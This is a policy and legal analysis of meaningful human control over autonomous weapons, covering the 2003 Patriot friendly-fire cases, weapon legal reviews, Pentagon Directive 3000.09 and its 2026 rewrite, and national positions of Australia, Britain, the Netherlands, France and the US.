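Merel Ekelhof, a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, gave the ICRC meeting a more detailed account, based on NATO's targeting procedure. The commander first states what the mission should achieve and within what limits. Staff then identify possible targets and check that the law and the rules of engagement allow attacks on them. Next they work out which available weapons would have the desired effect, and match weapons to targets. The unit assigned the task repeats these steps in more detail before it uses force, and someone assesses the result afterwards. An autonomous weapon operates only in the phase when the unit uses force. By then the mission's planners have chosen the weapon, and they can restrict where and for how long it searches.

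Neither account fully covers procurement. Targeting staff can choose only from weapons the armed forces already own, so they cannot choose a weapon with an abort function if the ministry never bought one. In its fuller discussion of control, the Council recognised that people also exercise judgment during design and procurement, and it asked for realistic tests, training, and displays that give people relevant information in time to decide. Ekelhof also thought that meaningful human control had a role in weapon design and in reviews.

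Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called the Dutch approach overly permissive because it locates control at the planning stage. This seems right as a criticism of the general idea. People plan nearly every military operation, so a test that requires only human planning would exclude very little. The Council's report is stricter in its details. It states that a commander must not deploy the weapon in a situation it is unsuited for, and that control would end if people could no longer predict how the weapon would behave. Ekelhof also warned that machines might at some point dominate the targeting process, for instance by drawing up their own target lists.

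In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single level of control for all weapons and all uses. They want people to keep three roles, which roughly mean being able to catch the machine's failures ("fail-safe actor"), answering for what it does ("accountability attractor") and making the moral choice ("moral agency enactor"). The fail-safe role most obviously depends on acquisition, because nobody can fill it if the munition's designers provided no way to intervene.

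### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Bode and Watts count eleven Patriot engagements in the operation, including these two, while a speaker at the ICRC meeting gave the total as thirteen. On 25 March, a Patriot battery also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot did not know that the radar was friendly and destroyed it.

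Patriot's software classifies objects in the air by how they fly and where they come from, and shows them to the crew as symbols. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's. The crew interrogated the aircraft electronically to see whether it was friendly and received no reply. The crew made the decision to fire, and they had about a minute to make it.

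Bode and Watts trace much of what went wrong to choices that other people had made before that minute began. According to the British inquiry, the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, when they could have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Criteria that are too narrow, however, will miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes in at another angle. Someone had set this balance in advance for threats worldwide, and the crew had no practical way to adjust it for a war in which many friendly aircraft were flying.

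The army also knew about some of the faults. Patriot's difficulty in identifying friendly aircraft had appeared in many training exercises, and the US Defense Science Board, which examined the system's performance afterwards, was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. The army knew of problems with classifying objects too, but it treated them as a software matter that it expected to fix soon and did not explain them to the crews. It had become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced the training and experience of the operators. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

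These cases do not show that procurement alone caused the deaths. The inquiry also listed the firing doctrine, the battery's orders and whether the Tornado's own identification equipment was working as factors. Some of these factors concern deployment, and the last has nothing to do with Patriot's design. Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because the systems had shot down the wrong aircraft, so the cases cannot show how often such systems fail.

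A speaker at the ICRC meeting gave a more favourable example, C-RAM, a system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, its bullets destroy themselves if they miss, and the commander can switch it off at any time. The speaker knew of no reported civilian harm in eleven years. The comparison is loose, because C-RAM has a simpler task over a smaller area, but it suggests that designers can improve an operator's position as well as weaken it.

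After studying 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts concluded that the interaction between person and machine at the point of use is decisive for control, more so than earlier stages such as research and development. They set three conditions for control at that point: operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. The Patriot crew lacked all three to some degree. But understanding the system and being able to question it depend largely on design, disclosure and training, so even on this account much of what secures control at the point of use has to be done years earlier. Bode and Watts add that stringent training is necessary but will not remove the problem, because the systems are fast and complex enough to overwhelm even well-trained crews.

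### Whether one stage can stand in for another

At the ICRC meeting, one speaker divided human control into the stages of development, deployment and operation, and asked whether control at the first two could make up for little or none at the third. Critics worry that governments will assume it can. A ministry could point to its purchase requirements and test results and declare that people had already exercised control, so nobody need consider the individual attack. Another speaker similarly feared that legal reviews might become a pretext for weapons that states should never have developed.

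Opponents of autonomous weapons had reason from the start to reject careful purchasing as a substitute for meaningful human control. In its account of the 2015 talks, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that human control was about prohibiting systems outside human control, not about building a "better" or "safer" autonomous weapon. If meaningful human control means control over targets, as it does for Human Rights Watch and IHRC, careful purchasing may be a precondition for it but is not a form of it.

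The substitution has some merit, however. In the invented example, a tenfold cut in the error rate exactly offsets a tenfold rise in look-alikes. If expected harm were all that mattered, engineers could compensate for less caution in the field, and might sometimes do better than a person would. Roff has since argued, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, that it would be illogical, and possibly inhumane, to prefer an unguided bomb to a more accurate system merely because a person released the bomb.

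But the offset works only if the place of attack is about as crowded as the engineers assumed, which someone has to check. A weapon that is acceptable with 5 look-alikes per square kilometre may be unacceptable with 50. Roff and Moyes also wanted a person to make a legal judgment about each attack and be answerable for it, which a lower error rate does not provide.

Zamani, writing for the Lieber Institute, comes closest to shifting the main focus to the earlier stages. He argues that meaningful human control works better as a structural framework than as an operational standard, because a battlefield test may not be workable in combat. He points out that the operator arrives late in the process and can influence a weapon only if its design allows it. He compares the principle to the legal tests for whether a state is responsible for what a private group does. Those tests suit state responsibility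 but fit badly when a court has to decide whether an individual aided a crime. Similarly, he thinks human control should shape the rules for designing, reviewing and approving weapons, and should not be used to measure what an operator did at a particular moment.

The Patriot evidence supports Zamani's point about the latecomer, but it is less clear that the rest of his argument follows. A structural rule could require the 12-minute cap, a tested error rate and an instruction about crowded places, but a commander would still have to apply the instruction. Zamani does not deny this. He objects to focusing *solely* on human intervention in the machine's behaviour, and he includes safeguards for the specific context before deployment. His argument gives a reason to write much of the rule for ministries, but it does not show that human judgment is unnecessary in an attack.

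Roff's essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law might seem to support the same shift. Roff, who helped develop the concept of meaningful human control, wrote the essay a week after an Austrian conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. She complained that others had misunderstood and misrepresented the concept for a decade. She described it as a set of processes and rules that people create and govern, and said it had never required physical control over a weapon, which nobody has had over any projectile after release, from slings onwards. She found all talk of the loop unhelpful, including talk of the wider loop.

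This corrects a real confusion but leaves the question of timing open. A commander who studies the valley, limits the search and orders the launch has followed a process, and has no physical control over the munition afterwards. An official who approved the munition five years earlier has followed a process too. Saying that control consists of processes does not tell us which of the two is enough. The 2016 paper answered this by requiring human judgment for each attack. Roff now gives the point less weight, at least in practice. She remarks that if a weapon can comply with the law, the level at which one analyses it "does not necessarily matter". But she also insists that meaningful human control involves wider considerations than a legal review, so she can hardly mean that approving a weapon settles everything.

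The usual reply to the worry about substitution is that duties at different stages add up. This is persuasive if it means that each duty must be met separately. The ministry's diligence does not excuse a commander who sends the capped munition into a crowded valley, nor does a lucky outcome excuse a ministry that bought a weapon with no usable display. The Advisory Council on International Affairs took a similar view of targeting, where it thought that both the commander who deploys a weapon and the operator who activates it can be held to account. The reply fails if it means that extra testing can make up for a commander who never asked what was in the valley.

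Dividing duties among many people can make it unclear who is to blame. The Council acknowledged that it may be hard to establish who was responsible for a bad outcome in a long and complex mission. One remedy it discussed is to fit the weapon with a device that records data for investigators. Someone also has to request this feature before the purchase, although it won't be needed until after an attack.

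In *Evaluating human control*, the organisation Article 36 proposed that any guidance for weapon reviewers come with a separate legal obligation to ensure meaningful human control and a prohibition on using systems that lack it.

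## Legal reviews and procurement rules that already govern acquisition

States that want human control to begin at acquisition can use existing procedures. A 1977 treaty obliges most governments to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it, and some defence ministries have added their own rules about autonomy. These rules deal more directly with how people will use the weapon than the treaty's narrow duty does, but ministries can rewrite them, while the treaty duty is binding.

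### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that applies to that state, would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty arises in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of the weapon, so it begins while engineers are still exploring an idea and also applies to a state that buys a finished missile from abroad.

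The provision also covers new "means or methods of warfare", which matters because autonomy often comes from a new combination of old parts. In a 2017 discussion paper on how weapon reviews could assess human control, the organisation Article 36 gave the example of an armed drone under direct human control. If the armed forces connect it to a separate computer that determines what it targets or when it fires, reviewers need to examine the whole arrangement again, even though the aircraft is the same.

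More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including China and Russia. The United States, India and Israel have not. The organisation Article 36 reported in its April 2016 briefing paper that some participants in the 2015 Geneva talks thought custom might oblige every state to carry out reviews. The argument is that every state must avoid using weapons the law forbids it to use, and can hardly do so without checking. But a customary rule needs widespread practice, and few states are known to hold reviews. The question matters little in practice for the United States, because Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it buys or modifies.

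### A review step by step

There is no agreed international procedure for these reviews, although the ICRC published a guide in 2006. Suppose a navy is reviewing a missile it wants for defending its coast against landing craft. The crew launches it towards a stretch of sea, where it circles for up to six hours and attacks the first vessel that matches a stored description of a landing craft. It has no data link, so nobody can redirect it or call it off.

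1. The reviewers establish what the weapon is and how the navy expects to use it. They need the design, the test results and the draft instructions for crews. They judge the weapon by its expected use, because soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully.
2. They look for a specific ban. Treaties forbid chemical weapons and blinding lasers, for instance, and many states have renounced anti-personnel mines. None of these bans covers the missile.
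3. They apply the general rules on weapons. The law forbids weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The missile has an ordinary warhead, and in tests it rarely mistook a ferry for a landing craft.
4. They set conditions. Since the weapon may be unlawful in only some circumstances, the reviewers can approve it for open water and forbid its use across ferry routes.
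5. They review the missile again if the navy changes it substantially, for example by adding converted fishing boats to the target description. A software update can be enough to require this, if it alters how people control the weapon.

At every step, reviewers ask whether existing international law would prohibit the weapon's use. They do not have to decide whether the weapon is wise, affordable or morally acceptable. The organisation Article 36 itself described reviews as a tool for implementing existing legal obligations, not for creating new ones. How reviewers treat human control therefore depends on whether they think existing law requires it.

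### How two reviewers can disagree

Suppose two lawyers, Berg and Silva, receive the same file on the coastal missile. Berg thinks existing law contains no separate requirement of human control, and Silva thinks it does.

Berg approves the missile on condition that crews keep it away from ferry routes. Berg considers the people who will use the missile, because a commander must take precautions before an attack and cancel it if the target turns out to be civilian. Berg therefore adds the condition that the navy survey shipping in the area shortly before each launch.

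Silva also asks whether the person who launches the missile can know enough about when, where and against what it will use force. Much can change during the six-hour flight, and the missile sends no information back. Silva withholds approval until the engineers either add a link that lets the crew cancel the attack or cut the flight to 20 minutes.

Near a busy coast, the practical difference may be small, because Berg's conditions already exclude many of the uses that worry Silva. It becomes much larger if the navy mounts twenty of these missiles on an unmanned boat and sends it to patrol empty ocean for a month. If no civilian ships are nearby and the target description is reliable, Berg sees no rule that the boat would break. Silva refuses this use, because a commander who sends the boat out in March cannot judge an attack it makes in April on vessels whose number and situation nobody knew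 in advance.

More testing would not resolve this disagreement, because Berg and Silva accept the same test results. They disagree about what the law contains.

### What is known of practice

In 2016 the organisation Article 36 said that fewer than thirty states were known to have national review processes. That is at most about a sixth of the number of parties to the Protocol, and little was known about how many of these processes worked. Six states had briefly outlined theirs during the 2015 talks: Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

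States mostly disclosed procedure, and the descriptions of national reviews in April 2016 continued that pattern. The ICRC had encouraged states to share their experience of reviewing existing weapons with autonomous functions. That experience could show what limits on time, area or targets reviewers had thought necessary, which is much more useful to know than which department conducts the review.

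States do not have to publish their reviews, or even disclose that they are conducting one, and no international body checks whether they comply. The organisation found a lack of evidence that reviews had prevented states from adopting problematic weapons. This is only weak evidence that reviews fail, because a ministry that drops a design on legal advice has little reason to announce it. But this secrecy also makes it hard for supporters of reviews to point to successes.

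States also differ in whether they consider human rights law or likely changes in the law when they review a weapon. Known review teams are generally small and consist largely of lawyers, who may lack the expertise to assess a complex technical system.

The British delegation told the 2015 meeting that weapon reviews had been "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". China and India were more doubtful about relying on them in April 2016. China is a party to the Protocol and India is not, so the doubts came from both inside and outside the treaty. Any government has reason to be cautious, since a rival's secret review gives it no assurance about what the rival has approved.

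### From national reviews to an international rule

In 2016, the organisation Article 36 argued for several reasons that better reviews could not replace an international rule. Only states considering autonomous weapons would review them, but the consequences would reach far beyond those states. Reviews also tend to cover one weapon at a time, often after the ministry has decided to buy it, while Article 36 was concerned about a gradual shift in human control across many weapons. Each approval could become a precedent for the next. For example, a lawyer who had cleared a missile that searches unsupervised for one hour might find it hard to object to one that searches for two.

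Ministries could remedy some of these problems by hiring engineers for their review teams and starting the reviews earlier. The organisation and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic were studying how regulators deal with medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. Their initial findings supported several phases of analysis, a new review whenever evidence of harm emerged, and independent bodies to enforce compliance.

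None of this would settle the disagreement between Berg and Silva. The organisation Article 36 pointed out in 2016 that international law did not specify how much human control a weapon needed, or what kind, so careful reviewers in different countries could still reach opposite conclusions. This is the organisation's strongest argument, because better staff and earlier reviews would not solve the problem.

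In 2016 Article 36 wanted the CCW to discuss reviews of all weapons separately from autonomous weapons. Its approach had changed by November 2017, when the Group of Governmental Experts first met. In a paper that year, it noted that some states wanted a new obligation of human control while others thought national reviews were enough, and it argued for combining the two. Someone would have to check individual weapons against a treaty obligation, and reviewers would need that obligation as a standard.

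The paper turned the four elements of control that Roff and Moyes had proposed into questions for reviewers. For the coastal missile, they would include the following:

- Which objects other than landing craft match the stored description, and how well did the tests examine this?
- Can the commander limit the area and the time enough to judge the consequences of each use of force?
- What does the missile report back, and can the commander switch it off or change its limits after launch?
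- Who is accountable for the missile's technical performance, apart from the commander?

The answers affect one another. A broad target description might be acceptable if the missile searched a small area for a few minutes, but not if it searched a large one for hours. The paper acknowledged that it drew no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. But reviewers would at least be answering the same questions, which would make their disagreements easier to see.

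It also conceded that without a new legal obligation there would be "no specific basis" for requiring reviewers to consider these questions. A ministry can still ask them as a matter of policy, and the Pentagon had been asking similar ones since 2012.

### The Pentagon's two approvals

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Department of Defense Directive (DoDD) 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required senior approval before formal development of certain weapons and again before fielding (putting them into operational use). The 2023 revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart, ethical principles for AI and a working group to help officials apply the rules, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, Breaking Defense reported.

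The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status, and know how to switch its functions on and off. Some of these requirements would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

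The armed forces must also test the weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The tests should give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intends. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Unless an exemption applies, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. They check that the design would let people exercise the required judgment, that it accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. They can stop a weapon with inadequate controls before the most expensive work begins.

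The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in the approval before fielding. By this stage, the armed forces must have demonstrated that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual displays, training and procedures. Lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's data, use or surroundings that could make it fail.

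A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Moving the coastal missile from open sea to a crowded archipelago could require another senior review even if its software stayed the same.

It is less clear whether the missile would pass review in the first place. The directive sets no maximum flight time and does not require every autonomous weapon to have a recall link. The engagement must match the commander's intentions, but a commander may intend a six-hour search without knowing what the missile will meet. The directive requires the three senior officials to decide for themselves whether that would leave room for appropriate judgment.

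Several kinds of weapon do not need senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons and defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that protect crewed ships from incoming missiles. The directive does not cover mines, so it seems to exclude even those like the CAPTOR, which identifies submarines and launches a torpedo.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on intention, since it covers weapons "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Two missiles with the same hardware could therefore need different approvals because the armed forces plan to use them differently. Programme officials must document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders may not use it outside the exemption without approval. Even so,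 the restriction may exist only in the instructions for a weapon that is technically able to search for targets itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, identifies the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate requirements on design, testing and legal review still apply. Legislative text reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would add notification requirements for such waivers to the US Code.

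Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders could judge the policy much better if they knew how many weapons, if any, officials have rejected.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

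On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July while the rewrite was pending, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual reviews could keep the rules in step with the technology, and they also give each administration regular opportunities to weaken or strengthen them.

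The memorandum requires AI systems used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is closer to the language of human control than American diplomats wanted to come in 2016. But the memorandum also directs agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and to update their procurement processes within 120 days to adopt the most advanced AI models quickly.

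Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether the Pentagon had analysed the risks well enough for such a short deadline. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from killing American personnel by mistake, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. That is reasonable, since commanders don't want missiles that attack the wrong ship, but it gives less assurance about human judgment, because a reliable missile may still attack without anyone having considered the particular target. Horowitz also thought Congress could usefully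 legislate to keep humans central to decisions about force.

A defence official also told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text does not support this if "in the loop" means approving each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out a process for approving such weapons.

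Congress considered putting some of these policies into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and bar it from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. The draft does not specify what that judgment would look like, as NOTUS noted. The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

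*Defining Autonomy* similarly proposes that software that selects targets and directs weapons should count as an autonomous weapon system if it can do so without further human intervention. Otherwise a ministry could buy targeting software in one programme and remotely controlled drones in another, and neither might look like an autonomous weapon, even though the two together could choose and attack targets. The organisation Article 36 raised the same difficulty in 2017 with its example of the drone and the separate computer.

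Contracts can also set limits during acquisition. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new Pentagon policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or block an AI system on which the armed forces depend.

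The government has a serious argument that elected leaders and commanders, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use their equipment. But under "any lawful use", a supplier can insist only on limits that existing law already sets. A supplier who shares Silva's concerns can therefore rely on them only if Silva is right about the law.

### Australian, British and Dutch policy

Australia's 2019 paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how armed forces build up control over force in layers, from design, testing and legal review through training to orders and rules of engagement. On this view, the coastal missile's missing data link would not be decisive, because other layers might compensate for it. The approach is realistic about how armed forces work, but its weakness is that officials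 responsible for one layer can assume that those responsible for another will exercise the missing judgment.

Australia has not adopted meaningful human control as its international position. It was not among the 42 states that endorsed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website.

British policy uses several formulas for human control. The defence ministry's current rules on AI, issued in November 2024, refer to "appropriate human oversight". According to The Cove, the wider policy framework speaks of meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording allows officials to require different controls for a ship's defensive gun and for a missile that searches a coastline, but it gives them no guidance for cases where people are involved in a way that suits the context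 and still know too little to control the attack.

The Dutch position is more definite. In 2016 the Netherlands refused to support the deployment of weapons without meaningful human control, and in a 2017 working paper it rejected such weapons outright. The paper described meaningful human control as a standard that derives from existing legislation and practices. A Dutch reviewer who followed the paper would therefore reason like Silva and treat a lack of control as a legal defect.

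The Dutch government relied partly on this view to argue that no new legal rule was necessary. The organisation Article 36 replied that the standard should be explicit even if the law already implied it, because growing autonomy could erode the meaning of established legal terms. The example of Berg and Silva supports this reply, because it shows that a reviewer in another country can read the same law and not find a standard that is only implicit.

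### Human control or sound management

A check during acquisition amounts to human control, in a useful sense, if officials must establish whether users will be able to understand the weapon, limit it and judge its attacks, and can reject it if not. Other checks may be valuable, but a ministry would want most of them for any complicated machine.

| Check | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Legal compliance; also human control if the reviewer counts it as a legal requirement |
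| Pentagon's senior approvals | Human control at acquisition, although the Pentagon calls it judgment and leaves the level open |
| Reliability and cybersecurity tests | Sound management, on which control depends |
| Australia's system of control | A framework for human control, without a fixed minimum for each weapon |
| British policy | A commitment to human control, with the amount left to context |
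| Dutch policy | Human control as a condition of deployment, and so indirectly a test for purchases |

An error rate found in testing helps ministry officials manage a programme and compare suppliers, but it contributes to human control only if the commander knows it. The Pentagon's requirement to train crews in a weapon's limitations therefore matters as much as its requirement to test for them.

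## The objection that meaningful human control is subjective

Berg and Silva, the two invented reviewers of the coastal missile, disagreed about whether the law requires human control. Even if they agreed that it does, they could still argue about whether a six-hour search with no data link leaves the commander in meaningful control. Critics of the principle expect that such arguments will never be settled.

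These critics often conflate several complaints. In 2016 Meier called the term "subjective and thus difficult to understand", which conflates subjectivity with vagueness. A term is subjective if the result depends on who applies it, and vague if it sets no threshold. France made a separate objection, that the term is incoherent when applied to autonomous weapons.

### Vague, subjective or incoherent

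The missile illustrates the charge of vagueness. Most people would agree that a commander who sends it out for a month has no meaningful control, and that one who fires it at a ship in plain view does. But the phrase doesn't specify whether control ends after 20 minutes, an hour or six hours. People also disagree about what kind of control is required. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which asked what the control should apply to, observed that some people take human control to mean an operator who makes every critical decision. Others think that sound design and reliable functioning are enough, even if nobody approves each attack. Two governments could therefore sign the same treaty and, in good faith, reach opposite conclusions about the missile.

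A treaty could remove the vagueness by setting a threshold, such as a 20-minute limit on unsupervised searches, although the limit might be arbitrary. Subjectivity is harder to remove because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the control is meaningful. UNIDIR called "meaningful" inherently subjective for this reason. A naval officer may think an hour-old radar picture is recent enough for open sea, while a human rights lawyer thinks it far too old for a decision to kill. Subjectivity matters more for weapons than for most things because each government reviews its own, usually in secret. A ministry that wants a missile has an incentive to find the commander's control meaningful, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the ministry had misapplied the term.

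According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, France in 2016 described LAWS as mobile systems that adapt to their surroundings and select and fire on targets with no link of communication or control to the chain of command. France argues from this definition that a weapon under meaningful human control has such a link and so is not a LAWS. On this view, demanding meaningful human control over LAWS is contradictory, like demanding that every unmanned aircraft carry a pilot, and replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective" or "significant" doesn't remove the contradiction.

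The argument is valid if one accepts France's definition, but it shows only that nobody could *regulate* such weapons by requiring control over them. A *ban* on weapons that lack meaningful human control would still make sense, and it would cover everything in the definition. France's definition is also not the only one available. The ICRC's covers any weapon designed to select and engage targets without human intervention after activation, so people can still exercise control through the decision to activate it and through limits on time, area and targets. France itself relied on that kind of control when it told the 2016 meeting that commanders who activated LAWS would continue to exercise judgment about the likely presence of civilians and the weapon's limitations, which is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of control.

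By the time the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), France had divided these weapons into two categories. It wanted to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons, which operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It wanted to regulate "partially" autonomous ones, to which commanders assign tasks such as target selection within a set framework, and it asked for "sufficient human control" over them. This removes the contradiction but leaves little in the prohibited category, since France and Britain both thought in 2016 that fully autonomous weapons might never exist because they would have no military use. The hard cases are all partially autonomous weapons, and for those "sufficient" is as open to interpretation as "meaningful".

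Definitions that depend on the absence of people have another weakness, which the State of Palestine raised in its submission to the same report. The engineers could add a data link to the coastal missile so that an officer ashore must press a key before each attack but sees nothing of the target. The missile would no longer attack "without human intervention", so the rules might not cover it at all. Palestine called this a "nominal human input", one that brings no wider information to the decision and does not materially affect it. Because a manufacturer can add a key cheaply, a precise test of whether any person took part may be less useful than a vague word like "meaningful".

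### Whether "control" is the wrong word

The United States goes further, stating in its 2024 submission that a focus on "control" would "obscure rather than clarify" the genuine challenges. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, gives the reasoning. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, pressing the button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike.

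Taking control away from people can also serve their intentions better. The paper gave the example of an American system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Similarly, a homing missile flies itself but gives the people who fire it more control over what they hit. The paper added that control systems differ so much between weapons that lessons from one may be of little use for others. It concluded that the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

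Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "control". The operator who presses the button by reflex closely resembles the one in Roff and Moyes's premise, who lacks control. The American paper uses "control" to mean operating the weapon, whereas Roff and Moyes mean informed influence over what the weapon does. The American criticism would be justified against a rule that required manual control, but the word "meaningful" is there partly to exclude that reading.

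The aircraft example is also of limited use, because pilots practically never want to hit the ground and engineers can therefore assume the same intention for every flight, while a commander's wish to hit a particular vessel can change within the hour. The United States recognised this. In its paper, it counts even an attack on an authorised target as possibly "unintended" if circumstances change significantly in the meantime, for instance because the parties have negotiated a ceasefire. A missile that nobody can recall for six hours is therefore a problem in American terms too. Intention and control can still differ when a commander deliberately orders a long search without knowing what the missile will find. The missile then does what the commander intended, but it is doubtful that the commander controls whom it attacks.

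### Open standards in existing law

Lawyers already apply many terms that have no threshold. UNIDIR noted that treaties use "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining them, and thought that meaningful human control might not need a precise definition either. Two rules that protect civilians also depend on such terms, since proportionality forbids "excessive" harm and attackers must take "feasible" precautions.

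In 2000 a committee examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor at the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It described the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target as "high but not absolute", and allowed commanders and aircrew some discretion in how they used their resources. On proportionality, it began with two easy cases: an attacker may not bomb a refugee camp only because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Between these extremes, the committee accepted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh lives and military advantage differently. It used the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as its standard, and expected such commanders to agree in many clear cases and disagree about close ones.

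One of those close cases was the railway bridge at Grdelica, in eastern Serbia. An aircraft launched a guided bomb at the bridge, and a passenger train moved onto it while the bomb was in flight. The crew then came round and dropped a second bomb on the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee considered the bridge a lawful target and saw no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second, but all concluded that the prosecutor should not investigate. Although the open standard left room for disagreement, they could use it to identify the relevant facts, reach a decision and publish their reasons.

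Published decisions like this one give later lawyers something to compare a new case with. Military training should also help if it teaches officers to weigh the same facts in roughly the same way, but *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) found that proportionality judgments did not converge to a reasonable degree among officers or among legal and moral experts. The study put proportionality decisions to experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries and laypeople. The sample included 289 academics and 234 officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers did respond well to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract.

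This result weakens both sides' arguments. If a standard were useless whenever the answer depended on who judged, proportionality would be useless too, yet the United States relies on it to govern autonomous weapons. But the comparison gives only weak support to meaningful human control, because Statman and colleagues concluded that their findings cast doubt on how reliably proportionality protects civilians, even when armies try to respect it.

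Meaningful human control also lacks some of what has made the older terms usable. Judging whether harm is "excessive" means comparing the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage, but the word "meaningful" on its own does not indicate what the control is for. The law judges proportionality from the position of a reasonable commander, but it is unclear whether a reasonable commander, engineer or weapon reviewer should judge whether control is meaningful. The committee published its reasoning, but weapon reviewers rarely do, so other governments might not see even a well-developed practice of assessing control. UNIDIR suggested starting by studying how much people oversee highly automatic systems such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, and asking why these had not caused widespread concern. Until there are cases to draw on, the answers would be the closest substitute for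 case law.

The wording of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no less subjective than that of "meaningful human control". The United States itself called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no fixed level of judgment suits every context. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, which is critical of meaningful human control, called the American phrase "still fairly vague and subjective". China said in 2018 that both concepts were rather general and needed further work.

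The American formula is workable inside the Pentagon because Directive 3000.09 names the officials who decide whether the level of judgment is appropriate, specifies the evidence they need and requires them to decide at fixed points. Another government could adopt the same procedures for meaningful human control. Neither phrase would work as well between governments, because nobody has the authority to decide for all of them. Subjectivity is therefore a good reason to want procedures and published decisions, but not to prefer one formula to the other.

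### The elements of control in the 2024 report

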